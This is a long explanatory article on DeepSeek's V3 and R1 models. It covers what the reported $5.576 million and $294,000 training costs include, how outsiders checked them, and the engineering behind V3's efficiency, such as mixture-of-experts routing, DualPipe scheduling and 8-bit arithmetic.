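# DeepSeek's low reported training costs and whether frontier AI progress depends on capital

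## What did DeepSeek announce, and why did it matter for the cost of advanced AI?

DeepSeek is a Chinese company in Hangzhou that develops large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In late December 2024 it released a model called V3 and said the computing for its final training run cost $5.576 million. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a "reasoning" model built on V3 that writes out its working before it answers. On 27 January, chip stocks fell sharply. American developers were spending far more on their frontier models, those among the most capable at a given time, and some expected to spend billions soon. If DeepSeek had come close to the frontier for under $6 million, AI progress might depend much less on money than the industry had assumed.

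### From hedge fund to AI laboratory

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund co-founded by Liang Wenfeng that trades using mathematical models. Fortune (2025), drawing on the Financial Times, traced the AI work to 2021, when Liang began buying thousands of Nvidia graphics processors as a side project, before the US government limited exports of such chips to China. One business partner recalled not taking Liang seriously when he talked about building a 10,000-chip cluster. High-Flyer went on to build one with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, at a cost of 1 billion yuan, according to *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), a profile by the Chinese business publication 暗涌Waves.

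In April 2023 High-Flyer announced plans to "explore the essence of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work a person can), according to another Fortune (2025) article. Within months the fund had set up DeepSeek as an independent research group led by Liang. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, written when the company still had a low profile, described a laboratory that was funded entirely by High-Flyer, had no plans to raise more money, and charged so little for its models that it started a price war in China.

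DeepSeek became known for cheap AI, but it began with a rich parent company, High-Flyer, and a large stock of chips. High-Flyer could afford the cost of entering the large-model field, which the 2023 profile in 暗涌Waves put at 50 million yuan, plus about 10 million for each training run. According to the profile, small companies would struggle to keep up.

### The two releases

V3 and R1 are open-weight models, meaning DeepSeek published their trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine a model's behaviour, for anyone to download and run. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) claimed performance comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then leading models from the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Taboga's Bank of Italy analysis, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), reports that R1 was broadly level with OpenAI's reasoning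 model o1 on mathematical and scientific tests. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens (words or parts of words) of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for the same amount from o1-preview.

Investors reacted several days later, after the first adoption figures and outside analyses had circulated. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, then lost 17 percent of its market value in one trading day.

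In September 2025, the journal Nature published a peer-reviewed paper on R1, whose supplement gave a second cost figure of $294,000 for training R1. That was on top of the roughly $6 million for the model R1 was built on, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. US companies and officials have questioned some of DeepSeek's statements about its costs and technology, CTV News noted in its coverage of the paper. The dispute is partly about facts and partly about what people mean by the cost of a model.

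### How developers make a language model

The work starts with pre-training, in which developers run enormous amounts of text through a network with initially random parameters and have it predict each token from the ones before. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the network's errors. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* that pre-training often takes months on tens of thousands of chips. DeepSeek's researchers reported using 2,048 chips for just under two months. The result of pre-training is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but makes a poor assistant.

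Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers first fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

DeepSeek made unusually heavy use of reinforcement learning to train R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company's researchers started from V3's base model and first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, on mathematics, coding and logic problems with checkable answers. The model generated 16 answers to each question. Rules scored each answer for a correct result and for working in the required format, and the training algorithm reinforced answers that scored above the group's average. Although the researchers did not show the model how to reason, its accuracy on problems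 from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. R1-Zero's working was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for R1 the researchers added fine-tuning on readable examples and a further round of reinforcement learning.

A developer pays for a training run once, but serving the model to users takes computing for every question, so serving costs grow with use. The $2.19 and the $60 are prices for serving, while the $5.576 million is a training figure, and a low figure for either does not by itself establish a low cost for the other.

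### What "cost" can mean

Training is usually priced in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that most developers train on, working for one hour. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a less powerful version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market after the US banned exports of the H100 there. Each trillion tokens of pre-training took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on the whole cluster. DeepSeek counted 2.788 million GPU-hours in all and assumed a rental price of $2 for each, which gave a total of $5.576 million.

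Newer chips do more computing in an hour, so the amount of computing in a GPU-hour depends on the chip. To compare amounts of computing directly, researchers count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or multiplication. Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), estimates that AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the current wave of AI, took about 470 quadrillion FLOP to train, and that GPT-4o took about 80 million times as many.

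The "cost" of a model can refer to three different sums. The run cost is the price of the computing used in the final training run, which produces the released model. Development cost also includes earlier experiments, failed runs, data and staff. Capital expenditure is spending on lasting assets, such as chips, servers and data centres, that will be used for many models.

The cost of a model varies widely depending on what is counted. Outsiders have estimated several of these figures for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) put the cost of its training run at $40 million, counting only electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run. Including the experiments and other computing used to develop GPT-4 raised the hardware cost to about $90 million, before salaries. Research staff made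 up between 29 and 49 percent of total development cost for the four models they examined this way. Buying the hardware outright cost an estimated $800 million. Figures of $40 million and $800 million for GPT-4 can therefore both be correct, and comparing different kinds of figures can make a company look more extravagant or thrifty than its rival.

### What people believed about costs in January 2025

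Stanford HAI, which began publishing estimates of training costs in 2024, gave 2025 estimates of about $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. These are run costs at the prices cloud companies charge to rent chips. Large developers pay less because they own their hardware or negotiate private deals, which is why the GPT-4 figure is about double the one from Cottier and colleagues. DeepSeek's figure for V3 is also a run cost at a rental price, so the comparison is reasonably fair. By these figures, V3 cost roughly one-fourteenth as much as GPT-4 and one-thirtieth as much as Llama 3.1 405B.

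Developers themselves disclosed little about training costs. At an MIT event in 2023, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman was asked whether GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train. He answered that it had cost more than that and did not elaborate, according to TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. CTV News gives his answer as "much more". It is unclear whether Altman meant the final training run or all of the model's development.

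People worried more about how fast training costs were growing than about how high they already were. Cottier and colleagues studied 41 models that each ranked among the ten most compute-intensive at release. They found that the cost of a training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (90 percent confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), doubling about every nine months. If costs kept growing at that rate from GPT-4's level, a frontier training run would cost $1 billion around the start of 2027, and they concluded that only the best-funded organisations would be able to stay at the frontier. Meyer (2024), in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, reported similar fears among experts that spring.

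Amodei expected training costs to rise even faster. In an April 2024 interview covered by The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO believes leading AI models will soon cost up to ten*, he put the cost of existing models at around $100 million, those then in training at closer to $1 billion, and those of 2025 and 2026 at $5 billion or $10 billion. A few months later, in remarks quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway*, he spoke of $10 billion or $100 billion by 2027 at the latest. In November, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he instead gave $100 billion as the cost of the computing clusters that companies hoped to build by 2027. Public discussion often conflates this kind of capital expenditure with the cost of a single training run.

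The forecasts were based on an observed pattern known as the scaling laws. Amodei described the underlying hypothesis at the Council on Foreign Relations, saying that fairly simple algorithms get better at all kinds of cognitive tasks when they are trained with more computation and more data. Researchers had measured the trend when models cost $1,000 or $10,000, and they predicted that it would hold when models cost $10 billion. If it does, developers can get better models by spending more.

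AI of a fixed quality was getting cheaper even as new capabilities became more expensive. Stanford HAI found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024.

### The argument that DeepSeek seemed to refute

Together these beliefs support what we can call the capital-barrier argument. Each generation of frontier models costs several times more than the last. The money has to come from investors and eventually from revenue, and neither can grow several-fold every year for long. The pace of frontier progress is therefore limited by how quickly funding arrives.

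The people who sign contracts for computing still have to worry about revenue. In a February 2026 interview covered by Fortune (2026), Amodei said that data centres have to be ordered one to two years before the income to pay for them exists. If Anthropic bought computing on the assumption of $1 trillion in revenue and took in $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt".

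The argument also bears on how suddenly AI might change the world. Some researchers expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and progress becomes very rapid. If each advance costs several times more than the last, even very fast automated researchers have to wait for someone to raise the money and build the data centre.

V3 looked like a counterexample to the premise about rising costs. If costs had kept growing after GPT-4 at the rate Cottier and colleagues estimated, the training run for a model at the leading edge of computing would have cost about $190 million by the end of 2024. DeepSeek, which had taken no money from outside investors, reported a cost of less than $6 million for a model it said was comparable to GPT-4o. Many companies can afford $6 million. If that is enough to get near the frontier, a shortage of capital is unlikely to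 be what limits progress, and the chips and data centres that American companies had planned start to look wasteful. Investors who sold Nvidia shares in January 2025 reasoned in much the same way.

One interpretation is that efficient engineering replaces capital, so the forecasts of enormous budgets were mistaken. After the Nature paper appeared, ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared the $294,000 figure with Amodei's $100 billion projection and said the projection had been "completely shot down".

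The rival view is that efficiency multiplies what capital buys. It relies on the idea of effective compute, which is the amount of computing used multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, or how much capability a given amount of computing yields. Amodei described this pattern on the Lex Fridman Podcast two months before R1, saying that Anthropic's smallest new model was about as good as its largest old one and that the company still planned a new large model. On this view, a tenfold gain in efficiency lets a developer with $1 billion of computing do what would have taken $10 billion before, and the developer with the most money still ends up with the best model.

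## What do the $5.6 million and $294,000 figures count?

Both of DeepSeek's figures are the costs of training runs, calculated from GPU-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* breaks down the $5.6 million for V3, and the supplement to the Nature paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) breaks down the $294,000 for R1.

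| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: context extension | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1: training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training R1 itself | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

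### The V3 figure

Pre-training makes up 96 percent of V3's total. In context extension, DeepSeek trained the model on longer passages so that it could handle inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, and then up to 128,000. This took the equivalent of about two and a half days on the whole cluster, and post-training took the equivalent of about two and a half hours. Part of post-training was teaching V3 to reason like a model from the R1 series, and the table doesn't list the cost of training that model.

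The main limit of the figure, which the researchers stated themselves, is that it covers only the "official training" of V3 and leaves out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, developers remove or change one part of a design to see how much difference it makes. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek staff, explains that the company tested each technique extensively on small models and tuned it briefly at large scale before combining them all in a single full run. The $5.576 million therefore excludes some large experiments, such as training runs to test low-precision arithmetic on versions of the previous model, DeepSeek-V2, with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters.

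The full run seems to have gone smoothly. The researchers reported that they never had to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model and repeat work.

The $5.576 million is a hypothetical price, since DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster and was never billed that amount. The researchers measured GPU-hours, so the dollar figure depends on the hourly price one assumes. At $1 per GPU-hour the run would have cost $2.8 million, and at $4 it would have cost $11.2 million. Buying such a cluster takes far more money upfront. At the cost per connection that Zhao and colleagues estimated, the network for 2,048 chips would cost about $9 million, not including the chips.

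### The R1 figure

DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 until September 2025, eight months after releasing it. According to the supplement, the company trained R1-Zero, the experimental first version, on 64 servers with eight H800s each. Those 512 chips ran for about 198 hours, which gives 101,000 GPU-hours. R1 itself took the same chips roughly 80 hours, or 41,000 GPU-hours, and creating the examples for fine-tuning took another 5,000. (The researchers also describe the 80 hours as "about 4 days". Four full days would be 96 hours, but the difference is worth only about $16,000.)

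R1-Zero accounts for more than two-thirds of the $294,000, so the R1 total, unlike the V3 total, includes at least one experiment. But it does not include the preparatory work DeepSeek did with a 30-billion-parameter model on its older A100 chips.

Calculating the training cost from secondary accounts may not give $294,000. The supplement gives the number of chips as "64*8", or 512, but BestHub's *DeepSeek‑R1 Costs $294K to Train, Hits Nature Cover* gives it as 648. With 648 chips, the same hours would cost about $370,000. CTV News, which carried a Reuters report, had the right number of chips but mentioned only the 80 hours for R1 itself, which account for $82,000.

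Adding the V3 run to the $294,000 brings the total to about $5.87 million, of which R1's own training is 5 percent.

### How the press mixed up the two models

In January 2025, many readers saw the $5.6 million figure reported as the cost of R1. The NZ Herald reported that DeepSeek claimed to have trained R1 in under two months for that amount. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* gave $6 million and 2,048 GPUs as the company's figures for R1. Both descriptions fit V3, which DeepSeek had released a month earlier, and the company had not yet said what R1 cost.

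The error hardly changed the total, since R1's additional training cost little. But it made a reasoning model as good as OpenAI's o1 look like the product of a single two-month effort. It also separated the figure from its caveat, which was in the V3 report.

In September, some news coverage made the opposite mistake and treated the small additional cost of R1 as the cost of the whole model. Scientific American wrote under its headline that DeepSeek made R1 for $300,000, although the article itself added the roughly $6 million for the base model, V3. CTV News compared the $294,000 with Altman's remark that "foundational model training" had cost OpenAI more than $100 million, and did not mention V3. The $5.576 million for V3 would have been a closer match, because Altman was also talking about a foundation model. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* noted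 that the figure excluded V3, but gave a range for V3 of tens of millions to several hundred million dollars and left out DeepSeek's own number. Estimates that high probably include much more than the final training run.

### Checking the V3 run

Some critics thought the run cost was false. Several experts told Fortune (2025) that DeepSeek's claims were probably misleading or "downright untrue". Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, which it could not talk about because of US export controls. V3's benchmark results were also a reason for suspicion, because they were much better than those of Meta's Llama 3 70B, which had taken around twice as much computing to train.

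Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, tested the claim in January 2025. It worked out how many operations the training should have needed and whether DeepSeek's chips could have done them in the time reported.

The standard estimate is six operations per parameter per token. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations again, which makes six. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active for a given token. The estimate for pre-training is therefore:

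6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training, or about 9.6 billion seconds of single-chip work. To perform 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, each chip had to average about 340 trillion operations a second. Epoch AI assumed the H800's peak speed was 1,500 trillion operations a second, so the chips would have run at about 23 percent of their peak, a percentage called utilisation. Epoch AI considered this unspectacular and said the real mystery was why the run had been so expensive.

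The result depends on which version of the H800 DeepSeek used. Nvidia made the chip as a PCIe card, which fits a standard server slot, and as a faster module called SXM. Epoch AI assumed the PCIe card, but Zhao and colleagues later disclosed that DeepSeek used SXM modules. Their measurements imply a peak of about 990 trillion operations a second in BF16, a 16-bit number format. The chip can work twice as fast in FP8, the 8-bit format that DeepSeek used for much of the training. Epoch AI's count of operations gives a utilisation of only 17 percent when measured against this FP8 peak of nearly 2,000 trillion operations a second.

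Zhao and colleagues themselves reported 39 or 44 percent, depending on how they counted the operations in attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Their percentages are higher mainly because they divided by the slower BF16 peak. They also counted about 250 billion operations per token rather than the 222 billion from the six-operations rule, which leaves out some of the operations in attention. At 250 billion operations per token, the reported GPU-hours imply that each chip averaged 386 trillion operations a second, close to the 385 trillion they reported.

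The reported GPU-hours also agree with the speed of the cluster. Zhao and colleagues reported that it processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that pace, 14.8 trillion tokens take just over 54 days, which gives a total within about 0.1 percent of the GPU-hours in the V3 report. All of these measurements come from DeepSeek, so their agreement is evidence that its account is consistent, but it is weaker evidence than an outside audit would provide.

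Low utilisation would be expected in a model of this kind. V3 sends each token to eight specialised sub-networks, most of them on other chips, so the chips have to exchange enormous amounts of data. Epoch AI calculated that if all of this traffic had gone over the network between servers, the first leg alone would have taken more than 11 days. All of it could easily have taken longer than the 55-day run. DeepSeek's engineers avoided or hid most of the delay, but some remained. Zhao and colleagues reported that each training step took 19.9 seconds, about two of them idle.

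### Why the outside guess for R1 was too high

Epoch AI also estimated that turning V3's base model into R1 cost about $1 million. The figure DeepSeek disclosed months later was less than a third of that.

In reinforcement learning the model generates the answers it learns from, so the cost depends heavily on how many it generates. The January version of the R1 paper did not give that number. Epoch AI assumed the same settings as earlier DeepSeek work, with 1,024 questions per step and 64 answers per question. From the charts in the R1 paper, it estimated 8,000 steps and an average answer length of 4,000 tokens. That comes to more than 500 million answers and about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, a little under a fifth of the compute required for V3's pre-training. Epoch AI warned that the number of answers was the largest source of uncertainty in its estimate.

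The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives the actual training settings for R1-Zero. Each step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and training lasted 10,400 steps. The model therefore generated about 5.3 million answers, roughly a hundredth of the number Epoch AI had assumed.

The guess would have been much further off if a second error had not partly cancelled the first. Epoch AI had assumed that the chips would work about as efficiently in reinforcement learning as in pre-training. At that efficiency, and with answers of the length Epoch AI assumed, 5.3 million answers would have cost roughly $10,000, but DeepSeek reported $202,000 for R1-Zero. The chips must have been far less efficient in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, although longer answers late in training probably account for some of the gap.

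The run used many more GPU-hours than its operations alone would need, probably because the chips spent much of their time waiting. A model writes an answer one token at a time, and DeepSeek had R1-Zero write answers in rounds of 8,192. If a round ends only when the model has finished its longest answer, a few long answers can keep hundreds of chips waiting. The run's 650 rounds took 198 hours, or about 18 minutes each. Epoch AI reported that DeepSeek's public service generated about 50 tokens a second for each user. At that speed, an answer of 32,768 tokens, the maximum for most of the training, would take 11 minutes, so 198 hours is a believable length for the run.

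### Could DeepSeek have under-reported the cost?

Epoch AI found no evidence that it had. The check on V3 uses the numbers of active parameters, tokens and GPU-hours. Outsiders can verify the parameters because DeepSeek published the model. Epoch AI calculated from the published configuration file that V3's specialised sub-networks contain 653 billion parameters, which fits the reported total of 671 billion. Outsiders have to rely on DeepSeek's own figures for the tokens and GPU-hours.

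Even so, a very large lie about the run is unlikely. The speed DeepSeek claimed was possible, since it reported almost six times as many GPU-hours as the chips would have needed at their full FP8 rate. If the run had really cost ten times as much, about $56 million at the same rental price, DeepSeek either used its chips very inefficiently or misdescribed the model or the data. If it described both correctly, the chips would have worked at around 2 percent of their peak, which is hard to believe of a team that published such detailed engineering. Alternatively, DeepSeek could have trained V3 on almost 150 trillion tokens and reported a tenth of them, but Epoch AI considered the reported 14.8 trillion reasonable and in line with other models of that scale.

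A smaller lie would be much harder to detect. If DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens and GPU-hours as it reported, utilisation would be the same and the run would have cost about $11 million.

Even if Wang's claim about secret H100s is true, it would barely change the run cost. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the weaker H20, but thought only about 10,000 were H100s. It also noted that the H800 has the same computing power as the H100, despite its slower links. With 50,000 chips working at the same efficiency, DeepSeek could have pre-trained V3 in a little over two days, but it would have used the same number of GPU-hours.

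The type of chip does matter for whether anyone broke US export law, which remains disputed. US officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s obtained after the export controls began, as CTV News reported. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

The calculation covers only the final run. DeepSeek has not published GPU-hours for the experiments that preceded V3 or for the trials on A100s that preceded R1, so outsiders cannot check how much computing they used. A company can own $1.6 billion of hardware and still use less than $6 million worth of computing on one training run. An estimate of $1.6 billion for DeepSeek's hardware is therefore compatible with the $6 million figure, though Tom's Hardware treated it as a reason to doubt that figure.

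## How did DeepSeek train V3 with about a tenth of the computing of Llama 3.1?

The closest comparison for V3 is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released as an open-weight model in July 2024. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours to train it, according to Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page that covers the whole Llama 3.1 family. DeepSeek used 2.79 million for V3, one-eleventh as many. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 GPUs, while the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison's *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, said that this level of capability was supposed to require clusters of about 16,000.

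Nearly all of the saving came from doing fewer operations per token. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so it uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, while V3 uses only 37 billion.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | V3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 30.84 million | 2.79 million | 11.1 |
| Parameters used per token | 405 billion | 37 billion | 10.9 |
| Training text (tokens) | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 1.05 |
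| Operations per token | 2,448 billion | 250 billion | 9.8 |
| Operations per second per chip | 344 trillion | 386 trillion | 0.9 |

Zhao and colleagues counted the operations per token. The speeds in the last row are those counts multiplied by the number of tokens and divided by the GPU-hours. V3's GPU-hours cover only pre-training, while Meta's cover all of the model's training, so Meta's chips were probably somewhat faster in pre-training than the table shows.

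Both projects therefore did about the same amount of arithmetic per GPU-hour. This is surprising, because DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which its chips can process twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Meta used a 16-bit format, as Lockwood notes in *Llama 3.1*. DeepSeek seems to have lost most of that speed advantage to the overheads of running a mixture-of-experts model. Without 8-bit arithmetic, V3 would probably have needed noticeably more GPU-hours.

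### Is Llama a fair yardstick?

V3 was at least as good as Llama 3.1 405B on most tests. In DeepSeek's own comparison of the two base models, V3 scored 61.6 to Llama's 49.0 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 65.2 to 54.9 on the programming test HumanEval. Llama was slightly better at predicting a varied sample of text and led 56.8 to 51.3 on a reading comprehension test. V3's lead in mathematics and code may be partly due to DeepSeek having raised the share of mathematical and programming text in its training data.

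But Llama 3.1 405B was not an especially efficient model. Qwen2.5 72B, a dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba, took less than a fifth as many operations to train, based on Zhao and colleagues' count of operations per token and the 18 trillion tokens in its training text. It still scored higher than Llama on MATH and several other tests in DeepSeek's comparison. V3 used about half as many operations as Qwen2.5 72B, which is a good result but much less startling than using one-eleventh as many as Llama.

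Meta had also considered a mixture-of-experts model, the design that saved DeepSeek so much computing. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says the company chose a dense model instead "to maximize training stability". A failed run at that scale wastes millions of GPU-hours, so Meta accepted using more computing to reduce that risk.

### Mixture-of-experts

V3, like nearly all language models, is a transformer, a stack of layers that process a token's representation one after another. V3 has 61 layers, and its representation of each token is a list of 7,168 numbers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In a large model, most of the parameters are in the feed-forward networks.

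In all but the first three layers, DeepSeek replaced the single feed-forward network with 257 small ones, called experts. Each token is processed by one shared expert and only eight of the 256 routed experts.

The choice works as follows. Each routed expert *i* has a learned list of numbers, **e**ᵢ, as long as the token's representation, **u**. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

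sᵢ = sigmoid(**u** · **e**ᵢ)

This is the affinity score, and it is high when the expert suits the token. The model picks the eight experts with the highest scores, after a small correction explained below. It then adds their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores, to the output of the shared expert.

The routed experts hold 653 billion of V3's parameters. Each token uses eight of these 256 experts, or about 20 billion parameters. The rest of the 37 billion parameters that a token uses are in the attention steps, the shared experts and other parts that every token passes through.

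Routing can send most of the tokens to a few experts. Those experts then get most of the training, while the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for uneven loads to the quantity that training minimises. The penalty can make the model worse, because it pushes tokens towards less suitable experts.

DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias, a number that the model adds to the affinity score when it picks the top eight. After every training step, the software lowered the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raised the bias of underloaded ones by the same amount. The bias affects only which experts the model picks, and the original scores still determine how much each one contributes. DeepSeek also kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

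To test the method, DeepSeek's researchers trained otherwise identical models with either the penalty or the bias. At 229 billion parameters, the model with the bias scored 74.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 70.7 for the model with the penalty. It also scored higher on HumanEval (46.3 compared with 40.2), but slightly lower on MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. In smaller experiments, a penalty worked as well as the bias if it applied to a whole batch of texts rather than to each text. The improvement seems to come from letting experts specialise in certain kinds of text, which both the bias and the batch-wide penalty allow.

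A mixture-of-experts model saves money in training and serving because each token needs fewer operations. But all 671 billion of V3's parameters have to be in memory, even though each token uses few of them. DeepSeek's service used groups of at least 32 GPUs to process prompts and at least 320 to generate answers, and the researchers admitted that a set-up this large could be a burden for small teams.

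The basic idea was several years old. Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025) pointed to GShard, a Google translation model from 2020, and Mixtral, an open-weight model described in a January 2024 paper. They concluded in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* that V3's architecture was not "an out-of-the-blue breakthrough". DeepSeek added the use of many small experts alongside a shared one, which it described in its own January 2024 paper, and the use of the bias to balance them. Before starting on V3, it had trained V2, which had 236 billion parameters, 21 billion of them active.

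### Hiding the communication

DeepSeek spread each layer's routed experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so tokens had to travel to their experts and back. DeepSeek reported that these transfers took about as long as the computing. If the chips had waited for each transfer to finish, they would have been idle about half the time.

Epoch AI calculated the 11 days for the outward journey alone by dividing the amount of data sent by the speed of the network. Each token's 7,168 numbers take up two bytes each and go to eight experts in each of 58 layers, which makes about 6.7 megabytes per token, or about 10²⁰ bytes for 14.8 trillion tokens. Epoch AI assumed that each of the 2,048 chips receives 50 gigabytes a second over the network between servers. The return journey and the backward pass, in which the training algorithm calculates how to adjust the parameters, make the total time several times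 longer.

DeepSeek's engineers first reduced the traffic between servers, because data moves about three times as fast between chips in the same server. They restricted the routing so that a token's eight experts are never on more than four servers. The token crosses the slow network at most four times, once for each server, and the faster internal links pass it on to the right chips. The engineers also sent tokens to the experts in 8-bit form, which halved the data sent in that direction.

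DeepSeek hid most of the remaining delay with a schedule called DualPipe. It divided V3's layers into 16 stages on different chips and split each batch of text into small portions. Each portion passes forward through the stages to make predictions, then backward to work out how to adjust the model. DualPipe pairs the forward work on one portion with the backward work on another, so that a chip can compute for one while it exchanges data for the other. It also feeds portions in from both ends of the pipeline, so the stages spend less time waiting for work.

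DualPipe uses extra memory because it requires two copies of the parameters, and DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip just to move data.

All of this saves training time, but it is hard to say how much. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* uses formulas, not timed runs of V3, to compare idle time under DualPipe and earlier schedules. The best evidence that the method worked is that measured idle time was about a tenth of each training step, which is low for a model with this much traffic.

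DualPipe was new, although it built on earlier work, including a 2021 schedule called Chimera that also ran a pipeline in both directions. DeepSeek needed it partly because the H800's links between chips in a server carry 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the H100. Developers with unrestricted H100s had less to gain from this kind of engineering.

### 8-bit arithmetic

8-bit numbers speed up multiplication and reduce the memory and data traffic that training needs. But an 8-bit format can represent at most 256 values, so rounding errors are large, and over trillions of tokens they could ruin a model.

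Extreme values make the rounding worse. Software normally multiplies a whole table of numbers by one scaling factor so that the largest fits into the 8-bit range. If one number is far larger than the others, the scaling shrinks the rest so much that many of them round to zero. DeepSeek's engineers used a separate scaling factor for each block of 128 by 128 parameters and for each group of 128 activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes as it processes text. An extreme value then affects the rounding only within its own block or group.

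The H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up the products of 8-bit numbers. In one of DeepSeek's tests, with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached almost 2 percent. To reduce this error, the engineers had the chip move its running total to a more precise 32-bit format after every 128 products. They also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the routing of tokens to experts, in 16-bit or 32-bit formats.

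The evidence that 8-bit training worked is fairly good. DeepSeek trained each of two versions of V2 twice on roughly a trillion tokens, once with 8-bit arithmetic and once with 16-bit. The prediction errors stayed within 0.25 percent of each other, which is within the normal variation between training runs. But the method could easily have failed. In another experiment, the researchers used coarser groups for one part of the backward pass, and the training of a 16-billion-parameter model broke down after about 300 billion tokens.

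According to Zhao and colleagues, no developer of a large open-source model had used 8-bit training before V3, although Nvidia's software had supported it for some time. SemiAnalysis wrote that the leading American laboratories had already been training this way for a while. Both may be true, since those laboratories publish little about their methods. DeepSeek's clearest contribution was to show publicly how to do it at this scale.

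### Predicting two tokens at once

A language model normally learns to predict one token at each point in a text. DeepSeek added a small one-layer module to V3 that also predicts the token after that, which gives the model more to learn from in the same text. DeepSeek took this idea, called multi-token prediction, from a 2024 paper by Gloeckle and colleagues and changed how the extra prediction works. SemiAnalysis said the technique had not been seen at such a scale before.

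DeepSeek tested the module on a model with 229 billion parameters. The model's HumanEval score rose from 44.5 to 53.7 and its GSM8K score from 72.3 to 74.0, while its MMLU score fell slightly and its accuracy at predicting ordinary text barely changed. The module thus appears to make training more effective for some skills, especially programming, but its extra layer adds to the computing that the training run needs.

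Developers can remove the module after training or use it to speed up answers. To speed up answers, the module guesses the token after next, and the main model checks the guess during its normal work. DeepSeek found that 85 to 90 percent of these guesses were right, which let V3 write 1.8 times as fast. Zhao and colleagues noted that the checking slightly reduces the total number of tokens the system can produce. Users get answers sooner, but DeepSeek's serving costs do not fall by anything close to the same factor.

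### Compressed attention

DeepSeek's most original method mainly saves money on serving the model. When a model writes an answer, the attention step in each layer needs two lists of numbers for every earlier token: a key, which helps determine how relevant that token is, and a value, which carries its content. The system keeps these lists in memory to avoid recomputing them. In a long conversation they take up a great deal of memory, and the chip has to read through them for every new token. Memory speed then limits the service more than arithmetic speed does.

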